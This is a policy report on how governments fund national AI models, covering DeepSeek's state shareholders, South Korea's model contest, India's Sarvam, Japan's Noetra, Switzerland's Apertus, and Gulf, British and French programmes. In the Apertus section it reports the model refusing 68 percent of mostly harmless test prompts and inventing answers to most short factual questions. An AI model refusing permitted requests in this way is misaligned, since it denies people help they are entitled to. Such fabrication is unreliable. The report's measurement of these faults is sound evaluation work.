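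The state's share of the funding did increase, but 27 percent of the money bought only about 4.7 percent of DeepSeek, because new shares made up 17.4 percent of the company after the round. Adding the AI fund's earlier stake brings the state's total to almost 5 percent. The true total is probably higher, because the headline numbers don't seem to include state money inside private funds. June's 2 percent, for example, counts only the AI fund's money.

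Nearly all the new state money came without voting rights. The October investors, who cannot vote, joined a second partnership that holds 17.265 percent of DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek's Second Funding Round Closes!* (Zheng, 2026). A company in which Liang holds 99 percent manages both partnerships.

The AI fund seems to have stayed outside the partnership again. *DeepSeek's New 100-Billion-Yuan Round Closes* (IT Home, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal value of its shares, rose by 3,471,211 yuan to 19,918,707. *100-Billion-Yuan Financing Lands!* (Zhidongxi, 2026) reports that the partnership took 3,438,974 yuan of the increase. The remaining 32,237 yuan is about 0.16 percent of the company, the share that 1 billion yuan would buy at a valuation of 615.5 billion.

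Tencent's contribution also suggests that the AI fund bought shares directly a second time. Tencent's reported 10 billion yuan bought 9.5653 percent of the partnership, so the partnership must have raised about 104.5 billion yuan, 1 billion less than the whole round. The fund's first stake shrank to about 0.23 percent when DeepSeek issued the new shares. With a second direct purchase, the fund would now own about 0.39 percent. This is inferred from the arithmetic, and the news reports give no updated percentage for the fund.

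The table below shows each investor's indirect share of DeepSeek, calculated by multiplying the investor's share of the partnership by the partnership's share of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Financing Closes* (Yang Xiaoxiao, 2026) gives the investors' shares of the partnership.

| State investor | Share of DeepSeek from the October round | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 1.32% | No |
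| CITIC Securities | 1.32% | No |
| Fund linked to China Life | 0.83% | No |
| China Telecom | 0.50% | No |
| National AI fund | about 0.39%, including June | Yes, if it bought directly again |

The October round therefore made the state a much larger investor in DeepSeek without giving it much more voting power. China Mobile has more than three times the AI fund's economic interest but has no vote. Liang's economic interest fell from 81.6 to about 67.4 percent. The issue of new shares explains the whole fall, so he doesn't appear to have sold any of his.

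### Profits, votes and influence

Economic interest is a claim on a company's profits and value. Votes decide its formal matters, such as the choice of directors. Influence is any ability to change what the company does, including as a customer, supplier or regulator. An investor can have any of these without the others.

Yan Junjie has a much larger share of MiniMax's votes than of its profits. His vehicles held 72.1 percent of the votes when the company listed, because their shares carry extra votes. After a further share sale in July, they owned less than a quarter of the company. DeepSeek's partnerships have much the same effect, because Liang's company decides how they use their shares.

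The AI fund's 0.39 percent stake is too small to pass or block any decision at DeepSeek. The stake may still be useful, because Chinese company law lets registered shareholders inspect a company's books, and most of DeepSeek's investors have received little information. One investor told Liu that their firm had declined to take part in June because of this lack of information.

The fund got a vote as an exception, while Tencent, which paid ten times as much in June, got none. Liang may have wanted the goodwill of a national fund, or the fund may have refused to invest on any other terms. Either way, the size of the fund's investment does not explain the vote. This suggests that the state had influence at DeepSeek before it had invested much.

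But that influence had limits. Yang reports that one state investor stayed out of the October round because its own rules forbade investing through such a structure, and DeepSeek did not change the structure. The company also screened investors and rejected at least one that several fund managers wanted to bring in. Investors who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek could do this because it had more offers of money than it needed. A start-up with only one interested fund, probably financed largely by the state, would be in a much weaker position.

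Some of the state's influence depends little on how much it has invested. StepFun dismantled its foreign holding structure in April 2026, when regulators were putting pressure on companies with such structures. The state can also use golden shares and limit foreign capital.

Stock listings will give the authorities more influence over AI developers. DeepSeek reportedly plans to submit a prospectus in Shanghai by the end of 2026 and to list in 2027 (Liu, 2026, *Has DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Financing Closed?*). It needs official approval to list, which gives regulators leverage over the timing that no minority shareholder has. CITIC Securities, one of DeepSeek's largest state investors, is also the adviser preparing the listing. A listing would let the June investors sell earlier and let state funds buy shares on the open market. Liang could still keep control, as Yan has at MiniMax.

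### Does state capital steer, follow or waste?

In July 2026 Xi Jinping urged financial firms to "invest early, invest small" and to favour "hard technology", which gives some support to the belief that state capital steers developers. Chen describes a system that turns such priorities into investments in private companies.

At DeepSeek, however, state investors came in late and spent heavily. They put in about 1 billion yuan in June and more than 28 billion in October, when the same percentage of the company cost about 75 percent more. By then DeepSeek had been famous for over a year and a half. WireScreen also found that state capital arrived after the company's founding at every developer where it found such capital. The evidence fits the state following these companies' progress better than it fits the state steering it.

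That evidence comes only from successful companies, though. Fund managers who raise most of their money from the state have good reason to favour fields that officials like. If they turn down a founder with other ideas, the company may never exist, and no share register will record the rejection. State capital could therefore steer the industry as a whole even while it follows the most successful companies.

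Chen also warns of waste through overcapacity. Rewards for filing models clearly risk this, because they encourage more models whether or not anyone needs them. The DeepSeek investment has a different problem, which is that private investors wanted more shares than they could get, so much of the state's money probably replaced private money rather than paying for research that would otherwise have gone unfunded. State companies and a state insurer also bought at a valuation that could fall sharply if AI turns out to be a bubble, but they may make a large profit, and some also want to do business with DeepSeek.

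On present evidence, the state does not control DeepSeek through ownership. Moonshot is harder to judge because its foreign parent's shareholder register is private. The ownership evidence does not show whether either company would refuse an official request.

Documents could settle part of this question, and the most useful would be shareholder agreements showing any vetoes, information rights or promises given to the AI fund. DeepSeek's prospectus should disclose some of these terms, along with its main customers and government subsidies. A veto over research or the sale of shares would give the fund far more influence than its 0.39 percent stake suggests.

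How developers behave when their interests conflict with the state's would be even better evidence. Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek cared only about making its models more intelligent, whereas the state's AI Plus plan is mainly about using AI throughout the economy. If DeepSeek moved its researchers to official projects that made little commercial sense, or trained on domestic chips that its engineers considered inadequate, that would suggest state control. Openly refusing such requests and still getting its listing approved would be strong evidence of independence. One case could be misleading, so researchers would also need to compare developers before and after they took state money with similar developers that never did. Such developers may be hard to find, because state investors supply over 90 percent of the capital promised to funds.

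## How South Korea, India and Japan pay firms to build national models

In China, most of the state's money reached DeepSeek after the company had succeeded. South Korea, India and Japan pay private developers before anyone knows how good their models will be. South Korea runs a contest for free computing time. India discounts computing time and may take a small shareholding in return, while Japan is financing one large consortium. So far this money has helped produce usable domestic models and teams that know how to train them, but no frontier model.

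### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry launched a contest for a national foundation model in June 2025. It chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The ministry gives the teams GPUs (the chips that train AI models), data and help hiring researchers from abroad. After each stage it tests the models and drops the weakest teams. Two winners are due to receive support until the end of 2027.

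The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the best models released anywhere in the previous six months, according to *Government to Open 4.7-Trillion-Won "Frontier AI" Call in December* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026). The target rises as better models are released, so a team that improves only as fast as OpenAI gets no closer to it.

The teams had to develop their own models "from scratch", but people disputed what that meant when the first models appeared at the end of 2025. Critics pointed out that Naver's model used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns pictures into numbers that a language model can process. Naver replied that it had chosen a proven standard part and that the core of the model was its own. The head of another start-up accused Upstage of building on a model from China's Zhipu, because some of the parameters looked alike. Upstage showed its training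 records to outside experts, and the accuser apologised.

In January 2026 the ministry settled on a minimum test. Developers could use published designs and code, but they had to start with untrained weights and do all the training themselves. Naver failed this test and left the contest. NC AI also left, because its scores were too low.

The ministry's test is fairly easy to check and ensures that a team learns how to train a model, but it is a poor measure of dependence on foreign technology. Alibaba cannot switch off an encoder that Naver has already downloaded, whereas every team relies on chips from Nvidia, whose exports the US government controls. The ministry lost Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, over a part that the company could presumably have replaced.

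### The elimination of Motif

The ministry then held an extra call for entrants, and the start-up Motif Technologies joined as a fourth team (Jung, 2026, *No Upset in the Second Round Either*). In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, even though its model had the best score on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports the scores in the second column below. The third column converts them to points out of the 25 that the index was worth in the contest, assuming that the ministry scaled them in proportion.

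| Team | Index score | Points out of 25 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | 47 | 11.75 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | 37 | 9.25 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.75 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.75 | Advanced |

Motif's ten-point lead over Upstage on the index was therefore worth only 2.5 points in the contest. A government agency's tests counted for another 15 points, expert reviews for 35 and user reviews for 25. *120 Billion Won in GPU Support for Three "National AI" Teams* (Ahn, 2026) reports that the best and worst teams were 2.4 points apart in the expert reviews and 5 points apart in the user reviews. A team could easily lose more in these reviews than Motif had gained on the index.

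The ministry said that Motif's technology was world-class but that reviewers found its model less usable than the others. Some people suspected developers of tuning their models to the benchmarks, but Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation, and the ministry did not penalise any developer over the suspicion. Motif objected to the result and asked for detailed scores. The ministry had published only averages and gaps, saying that a breakdown could harm the companies. By October the contest still had only three teams.

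The decision makes sense if South Korea wants a model for everyday use in offices and public services. It is harder to defend if the aim is to get within 5 percent of the frontier, because the ministry dropped the team that was closest on the best-known measure. The contest had both aims, and its scoring system let the ministry avoid choosing between them.

### The three remaining teams

SK Telecom's latest model has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion, and its average score on 14 benchmarks rose by 32.2 percentage points (Ahn and Seo, 2026, *LG, SKT and Upstage Clear the Second Hurdle*). LG also made its model much larger. Its research chief conceded that the gains might look modest but called the increase a necessary step towards the frontier. Upstage is concentrating on getting its model used, and plans to put it into the web portal Daum and add more Asian languages.

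The third stage runs until the end of January 2027, and the ministry expects to choose the two winners in mid-February. It also wants to create demand for Korean models. Its draft budget for 2027 included 250 billion won (about $186 million) for a free chatbot and public-service agents built on domestic models, according to *Science Ministry to Put 9.4 Trillion Won into AI Next Year* (Seo, 2026). Officials think this would be enough to rent about 2,000 GPUs and serve ten million people a day. SK Telecom leads one of the three groups chosen to run the service, and Kakao and KT lead the others, so a company doesn't have to remain in the contest to win this business.

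### What 1,000 GPUs can train

In the third stage, each Korean team gets about 1,000 GPUs for six months, which the ministry values at 40 billion won ($30 million). To convert this into training compute, one multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed that a real training run achieves, and the time in seconds. Nvidia's B200 chip can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, and a well-run project might achieve 40 percent of that. If the teams use B200s for 182 days, each has

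1,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.57 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is a ceiling, because a team also needs its chips for experiments, failed runs and fine-tuning.

Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is about 35 times a Korean team's allocation. Epoch AI also found that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that trend has continued, training a frontier model would now take roughly 4 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly 300 times the Korean allocation.

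The comparison with China is less discouraging, because each Korean team can now use about four times as much computation as it took to train DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024. V3 has 37 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per training token, puts its training at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Chinese developers have advanced since then, but the comparison suggests that a very skilled team can train a good open model with 1,000 GPUs.

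### A second, larger Korean programme

Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, has also concluded that about 1,000 GPUs per team will not produce a frontier model. In *Vice-Minister Ryu Je-myung: The Contest Will Continue* (Ahn, 2026), he says companies and experts agreed on the need to concentrate resources instead of dividing them among competitors. The ministry therefore plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) frontier programme in March 2027.

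The state would buy shares this time, and private investors would have to put in a similar amount. Because the money is equity, the state-owned Korea Development Bank must review the investment. The ministry has not decided whether to set up a special company or allow foreign investors.

The draft budget set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin-class GPUs, 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data and 25 billion won for training specialists. These items add up to 4.675 trillion won, which is almost certainly the 4.7 trillion that officials mention. The GPU budget works out at about $287,000 per GPU, so it presumably covers servers and other equipment too.

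Nvidia says a Rubin chip can train models up to 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation. At that speed, 10,000 of them would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in six months, roughly what was needed to train Grok 4 in 2025. Korea's second programme would give one developer enough compute to train a model that was at the frontier two years earlier.

Ryu accepts that matching the American companies is unrealistic and hopes instead to come close to China's best open models. He has dropped the 95 percent standard for the new programme, calling it vague, and is discussing a more specific target with experts. Even coming close to the Chinese models would be hard, since the Korean developer would have about $7 billion, including matching private money, less than a third of what DeepSeek raised in 2026.

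The plan has drawn criticism at home. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to abandon the contest's models if a better Korean one appears, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replies that many industries need cheaper, more specialised models. Bae is probably right about factories and banks, but the contest began with a different purpose. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon wrote that "what was lacking was our strategy", noting that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the government designed the contest, as quoted in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

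The timing is also awkward, because the ministry planned to invite bids for the frontier programme in December, two months before it chooses the contest's winners. Those winners may get some preference, but they are not guaranteed a place.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. Money for the frontier programme was to come from a new Future Response Fund, which draws on extra tax revenue from the memory-chip boom. Legislators cut the fund's project spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won, according to *Record 825-Trillion-Won Budget Passes the National Assembly* (Park, 2026). *201.5-Trillion-Won "Future Response Fund" Sets Sail* (Lim, 2026) attributes the cut to moving eleven projects, such as child benefits and youth housing, into other budgets. The account that would pay for AI still has 13.7 trillion won, so the frontier programme probably survived,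 though that total also covers other technologies.

The fund may not last as long as the programme needs it. The Assembly's budget office expects the extra tax revenue to arrive in 2027 and 2028 but to disappear in 2029 and 2030. A developer that wants to stay near the frontier will need new chips and another training run by then.

### India's cheap compute and small stake

India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.72 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion), about 44 percent of it for compute. The government signs up private data-centre companies instead of buying most of the machines itself. It pays up to 40 percent of the bill for approved users, which lowers the price to about 65 rupees (75 cents) per GPU-hour.

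In April 2025 the mission chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, as the first company to build a national language model. It allocated Sarvam 4,096 of Nvidia's older H100 chips for six months, with a subsidy of almost 99 crore rupees ($11 million). Those chips could provide about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, calculated by the same method as for the Korean teams. That is nearly twice the compute of a Korean team in the third stage. The subsidy was much smaller, partly because Sarvam had to pay the rest of the bill.

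The Indian government may receive 1 to 2 percent of Sarvam in exchange for the subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. It would hold convertible instruments, which are claims that turn into shares later. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, which is more than the subsidy but far too little to give the government control of the company.

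In February 2026, Sarvam presented two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at a summit in Delhi. It trained both from scratch in India, according to *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). In November it released an upgraded 105B model with better reasoning and Indian-language skills. Sarvam claims the new version matches Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on benchmarks, according to *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* (Kanchwala). Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheapest models, so Sarvam is still far from the frontier even if the claim is right. But Sarvam charges only 25 rupees (about 28 cents) per million output tokens, and a low price may matter more than top performance for a service that hundreds of millions of people could use.

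Private investors have put much more into Sarvam than the state has. In June 2026 the company raised $234 million, including $150 million from the Indian technology company HCLTech, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). By late October its total for the year had reached $346 million. That was 87 percent of the money raised by start-ups specialising in AI for Indian languages, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026).

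The government's choice of Sarvam probably helped the firm's reputation, and the subsidised chips helped it build models to show investors. But the subsidy alone doesn't explain why Sarvam attracted thirty times as much private capital, because the firm had already raised $41 million in 2023, before the mission existed. The concentration of funding also leaves India heavily dependent on one firm, although the mission supports several other developers.

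Sarvam next plans to build a model with more than a trillion parameters, at a fifth of the price of global rivals (Kanchwala, *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*). A model that size would probably need far more compute than the company was first allocated, and the private money makes the plan more believable than the subsidy does.

Singh and Sengupta argue that India has a different weakness, the lack of a coordinated way to update models, correct their biases and monitor them after release. They say India may therefore pay for chips and training without gaining lasting control. Sarvam upgraded its own model in November, but that doesn't show that the government could do so if Sarvam lost interest in public work or ran out of money.

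### Japan's move from many developers to one consortium

Japan began by spreading its money across many developers. In February 2024 its industry ministry launched GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge), which subsidises the computing power that AI developers rent. The first round supported ten organisations, including the start-up Sakana AI and a subsidiary of Preferred Networks. The second supported 20 and the third 24. Japan could therefore try many approaches, from language models to self-driving cars, but each developer received a fairly small share of the money.

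In 2026 the ministry backed a single company, Noetra, on a much larger scale. Noetra's 44 investors include SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. Telecompaper's *Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda back Japanese multimodal AI model project* describes its goal as a model that can handle several kinds of data, for use in robots and other "physical AI". That goal reflects Japan's strengths, since its manufacturers have years of factory data that American chatbot developers lack. The government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

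Japan plans to provide up to 1 trillion yen ($6.2 billion) in public support over five years. The ministry has committed 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) for the 2026 fiscal year, and the rest depends on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). The 2026 commitment alone is about twice the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget.

Much of the money will go to Nvidia. Japan intends to buy about 27,500 Rubin chips for a data centre in Sakai, near Osaka, by 2028, according to Taiwannet's *44 Japanese Giants Form "Noetra"* (2026). At the speed assumed for the Korean programme, these chips could provide about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in six months, nearly three times as much as the planned Korean cluster but still less than a frontier training run may need today. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a clear commercial interest in the project, attended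 the launch and called Japan's factory data a national treasure.

Noetra plans to release its first base model by March 2027, then add images and sound. By 2030 it wants a system that can predict how physical objects behave. Nobody can yet judge the results, because the company began full-scale work only in July 2026.

### Who owns the models and who pays for failure

| | Korean contest | Korean frontier plan | India and Sarvam | Japan and Noetra |
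|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the model | The developer | Undecided, but the state would hold shares | Sarvam, in which the state may hold 1–2% | Noetra, backed by 44 investors |
| Who loses if it fails | The state loses the compute; firms lose their own spending | The state and private investors, about equally | Mostly private investors | The state, for the sums already paid, and Noetra's investors |
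| Main conditions | Training from blank weights and passing each evaluation | Matching private money and a financial review | A small stake in return for compute | Progress before further payments |
| Measure of success | Benchmarks, experts and users | A new target, near the best Chinese open models | Benchmarks, price and private demand | Technical progress, then use in industry |

Private ownership matters less when a developer releases its model's weights. Sarvam's upgraded model is open, so an Indian ministry can keep a copy whatever happens to the company. Ownership matters more for the next version, which Sarvam could close or design for HCLTech's global clients. At the June valuation, HCLTech's $150 million would amount to about 10 percent of Sarvam, at least five times the stake the government may receive. Noetra intends to make its models widely available to Japanese companies,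 subject to security rules, which would give the public some return even without ownership.

The Korean contest best limits the government's losses from failure. If a team falls behind, the ministry can stop paying it after one stage, having spent about $30 million. The companies may suffer more because, as an industry official told Nam, elimination can make them look incompetent to customers. Japan can also withhold later payments, but it has put much more money behind one approach, and it would be politically difficult to abandon a company whose investors include so many of the country's best-known manufacturers.

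It is hard to judge how much of this work would have happened without public money. LG presented its EXAONE 4.0 model in July 2025, before the contest had produced anything, and both LG and SK Telecom can afford to rent GPUs. The subsidies may have made their models larger or led the firms to build them sooner, but both firms would probably have built models anyway. Public compute is likely to make more difference to a small company like Motif, which the Korean ministry praised for what it had achieved with few researchers and then dropped from the contest.

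## Public laboratories and state investors in Europe and the Gulf

South Korea, India and Japan pay companies to build national models and leave them in charge. Switzerland and the Gulf states build models in public laboratories or state-owned companies. Britain and France invest in private developers. Switzerland has published far more about its costs and results than the others have.

### Switzerland's public laboratory

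Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, build Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Their programme, the Swiss AI Initiative, started in December 2023 with more than 10 million GPU-hours on the centre's Alps supercomputer. Over 800 researchers from more than ten institutions take part. The programme also has a grant of 20 million francs (about $25 million). The grant covers 2025 to 2028 and comes from the body that supervises the federal universities, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company, also contributes.

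The Swiss computing time would be worth about $20 million at $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed in estimating V3's training cost. This brings the total to roughly $45 million, close to what Singapore gave SEA-LION. That total also covers projects other than Apertus but excludes most of the researchers' salaries.

The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in Alps. EPFL puts the main run at around 6 million GPU-hours and 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about twice the estimate for DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek built a much stronger model with about half the computation, so a shortage of chips cannot fully explain Apertus's weaknesses. Part of the difference comes from the design, because Apertus uses all 70 billion parameters for each token, nearly twice as many as V3.

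Public engineers did learn from the project how to run a job of this size. At first, a fault in the chips' driver software slowed training unpredictably, and another in the Linux operating system crashed whole machines. The centre's staff worked with their suppliers to fix both faults and now estimate they could repeat the run in about 90 days.

### Data rules and openness

Apertus follows stricter data rules than most models. Website owners can use a file, robots.txt, to ask automated collectors to stay away. The developers applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web as well, so if a newspaper opted out in 2024, they also removed its pages from 2015. They filtered out personal data and kept to permissive licences.

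They also tried to stop the model from repeating its training text word for word. They used the Goldfish objective, which skips some of the tokens in each passage during training, so the model is never trained to predict the whole text. This worked even for passages that appeared 128 times in training. But it can fail when the web data contains a second copy with slightly different spacing, because the method then skips different tokens in each copy and the model can learn the full passage from the two together.

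Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) that full openness prevents the use of some data and hurts performance. Teo's team still adapted Apertus for one version of SEA-LION because researchers can see exactly what went into it.

The team released version 1.5 in July 2026, again publishing its data and methods as well as the weights, along with a charter of the values it trained the model to follow. Anyone may use the model commercially. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside assessment of the model's public summary of its training data, gave the section on general information 82 out of 100 for completeness but only 48 for clarity.

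### How good Apertus is

Version 1.5 can process images and sound, and it follows instructions much better than its predecessor. The table gives some of EPFL's published results, in percent, for the 70-billion-parameter version and three rivals. K2-V2 comes from a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, Gemma from Google and Qwen from Alibaba.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | K2-V2 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
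|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 88.1 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 31.1 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 72.4 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 74.5 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 71.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

The last row is the most awkward for the Swiss, because models from California, China and Abu Dhabi all beat Apertus on a test that its own team wrote in English and Switzerland's four national languages. This weakens the claim that a country needs its own model to get one that knows the country, but doesn't refute it, because a test of facts reveals little about tone, dialect or whose view of a dispute the model adopts. The team also ran every model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have lowered the scores of K2-V2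 and other models designed to reason first.

Romansh, which has few speakers, is a better example of what a national developer can add. *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 report on the Swiss media site Persönlich, says Apertus now translates into Romansh much better. The language's umbrella organisation credits its own translation system with part of the improvement. A foreign company would have had little reason to arrange such help. But Apertus's original training covered 1,811 languages, while the later stage that taught the first version to answer users covered only 149, so the model probably offers much less for most of the 1,811.

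Accuracy is a bigger problem for public services. Version 1.5 invented answers to 60 percent of short factual questions, up from 54 percent for version 1.0, though it became much better at declining to answer questions about things that don't exist. It also became over-cautious. In a test of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it refused 68 percent of the prompts, up from 3 percent before the last stages of training.

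The best evidence from daily use comes from the Zurich digital agency Liip, which runs a tool that answers questions using the city's official website. The main version uses a cheap OpenAI model, and another uses Apertus. Liip's automatic scoring rated 59 percent of Apertus 1.5's answers as good, up from 40 percent for version 1.0. OpenAI's models also improved, from 70 to 87 percent, so the gap narrowed only slightly over the year.

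Liip's comparison reflects more than the difference between the models. Apertus costs about four times as much per token to run, so Liip gives it half as much source material for each question to keep costs similar. The Apertus version also uses a weaker search component. When someone asked who the mayor was, it replied that its documents did not contain the name. The comparison is still relevant to a city, which would be buying the whole service. By September, Liip had not yet used Apertus for any client.

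Apertus had passed four million downloads by then. Ibrahim reports that Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knew of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 derivative versions. The best-known public deployment is the canton of Ticino's translation tool, and CSCS has opened a service that gives Swiss academics direct access to the model (CSCS, 2026). This uptake is respectable for a research project but small for a national service. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, which built the Ticino tool, estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

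### State-owned developers in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates started earlier. In September 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), part of Abu Dhabi's government research council, released Falcon 180B, then the largest language model that anyone could download. Training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb, slightly more than DeepSeek's V3 needed fifteen months later. Although TII is state-owned, it rented the computing from an American company, Amazon, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in its cloud.

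Falcon fell behind the frontier. TII turned to smaller models, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion parameters. TII has released only part of its training text, and the licence for Falcon 180B restricted companies that wanted to sell access to the model. In 2024 the research council pledged $300 million to a foundation for open AI models. That is several times the Swiss budget, though the pledge is separate from what Falcon cost.

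Abu Dhabi's strongest open results now come from its AI university, which built K2-V2. The university based its first K2-Think model on Alibaba's Qwen and its second on K2-V2. In EPFL's tests with reasoning switched on, K2 Think V2 scored 84.6 percent on the 2024 problems of an American mathematics competition, compared with 27.9 percent for Apertus. Both models have 70 billion parameters and come from public universities that publish their data and methods. A public laboratory can therefore be fully open and still exceed Apertus's level in mathematics, although the two teams may not exclude the same data.

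Saudi Arabia created HUMAIN in May 2025 as a company under its sovereign wealth fund. HUMAIN took over ALLaM, an Arabic and English model that the kingdom's data authority had begun, and launched a chatbot based on it that August. In EPFL's 2025 tests, a preview of the 7-billion-parameter ALLaM scored 62.9 percent on general knowledge in English, two points above the small Apertus model. On a multilingual version of the test, it scored 50.6 percent, five points below Apertus. That score is an average over many languages, so it is not a fair measure of how well ALLaM's developers succeeded in their aim of serving Arabic.

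HUMAIN develops models and also builds data centres, which use chips from Nvidia and AMD and serve customers such as Amazon and xAI. In February 2026 it announced a $3 billion investment in xAI. The investment may earn Saudi Arabia a good return, but a minority stake in an American developer does not give the kingdom control of a model.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates need American permission to buy their most important supplies. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed HUMAIN and G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. State ownership lets a government direct a developer's work and fund it through years of losses, but it doesn't remove the need for foreign export licences. The Gulf states have responded by becoming valuable customers and hosts for American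 companies, which gives Washington a reason to keep approving sales but also ties their programmes more closely to American ones.

### Britain as a venture investor

Britain is buying small stakes in many companies. The UK Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million and invests on the same terms as private venture firms. The fund's website lists investments of £1 million to £10 million, but the site's search-engine summary gives a maximum of £20 million. Companies can also get fast-track visas, public contracts and awards worth up to £10 million, and up to 1 million GPU-hours on national supercomputers.

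The computing offer may be worth more to a young company than the money, but it will not train a frontier model. One million GPU-hours is about a sixth of the main Apertus run. On the same kind of chip, at the same efficiency, it would provide

6.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ 6 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations,

or a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. A frontier run might now need about 3,500 times as much. The fund's managers appear to understand this, since they ask for new designs that do not need a giant company's budget. They also look for companies in chips, health, scientific research and AI safety testing.

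The fund's early investments include Callosum, which makes software for running AI on a mix of chip types, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Even a £20 million investment would have been under 3 percent of that, so the state probably has little influence there. In a £5 million round, the same fund could be the main investor and might decide whether the company exists at all. Public money makes more difference in small rounds, but the companies raising them are also the most likely to fail or sell themselves to a foreign buyer.

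The British start-up Cosine promises a national frontier model. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company plans to train the model, Lumen Sovereign, on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Eleven organisations, including BT, HSBC, Lloyds and BAE Systems, have signed memoranda to help shape it. Signing a memorandum commits them to little, so orders would be better evidence of demand. The "frontier" label will also be hard to justify for a model trained on a machine with about 5,400 chips.

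The fund is part of a wider effort that includes the government's £1.1 billion sovereignty plan, of which £750 million is for a national AI supercomputer and domestic chips, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. The remaining £350 million is less than the fund, so at least £150 million of the fund must be separate from the plan. The June pledge of £400 million for sovereign compute may overlap with the £750 million, so adding up all the announcements could overstate the total.

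The plan's emphasis on machines is sensible for a country with many researchers and few large data centres. But Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that a business can host open models at home and still depend on a foreign company for the most capable ones. He calls this "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty".

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

France has concentrated its support on one company, Mistral, which former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in 2023. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, joined Mistral's first funding round and several later ones, and holds a minority stake alongside American venture firms and Nvidia. Private investors have supplied most of the money. In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, of which the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML contributed €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of the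 company.

The French state has also been a customer of Mistral, through the armed forces and France Travail, the public employment service. Such contracts can help a young company more than a grant because they show other buyers that the product works. Mistral releases the weights of only some models and does not publish its training data. France therefore gets less openness than Switzerland, but its developer can raise far more money.

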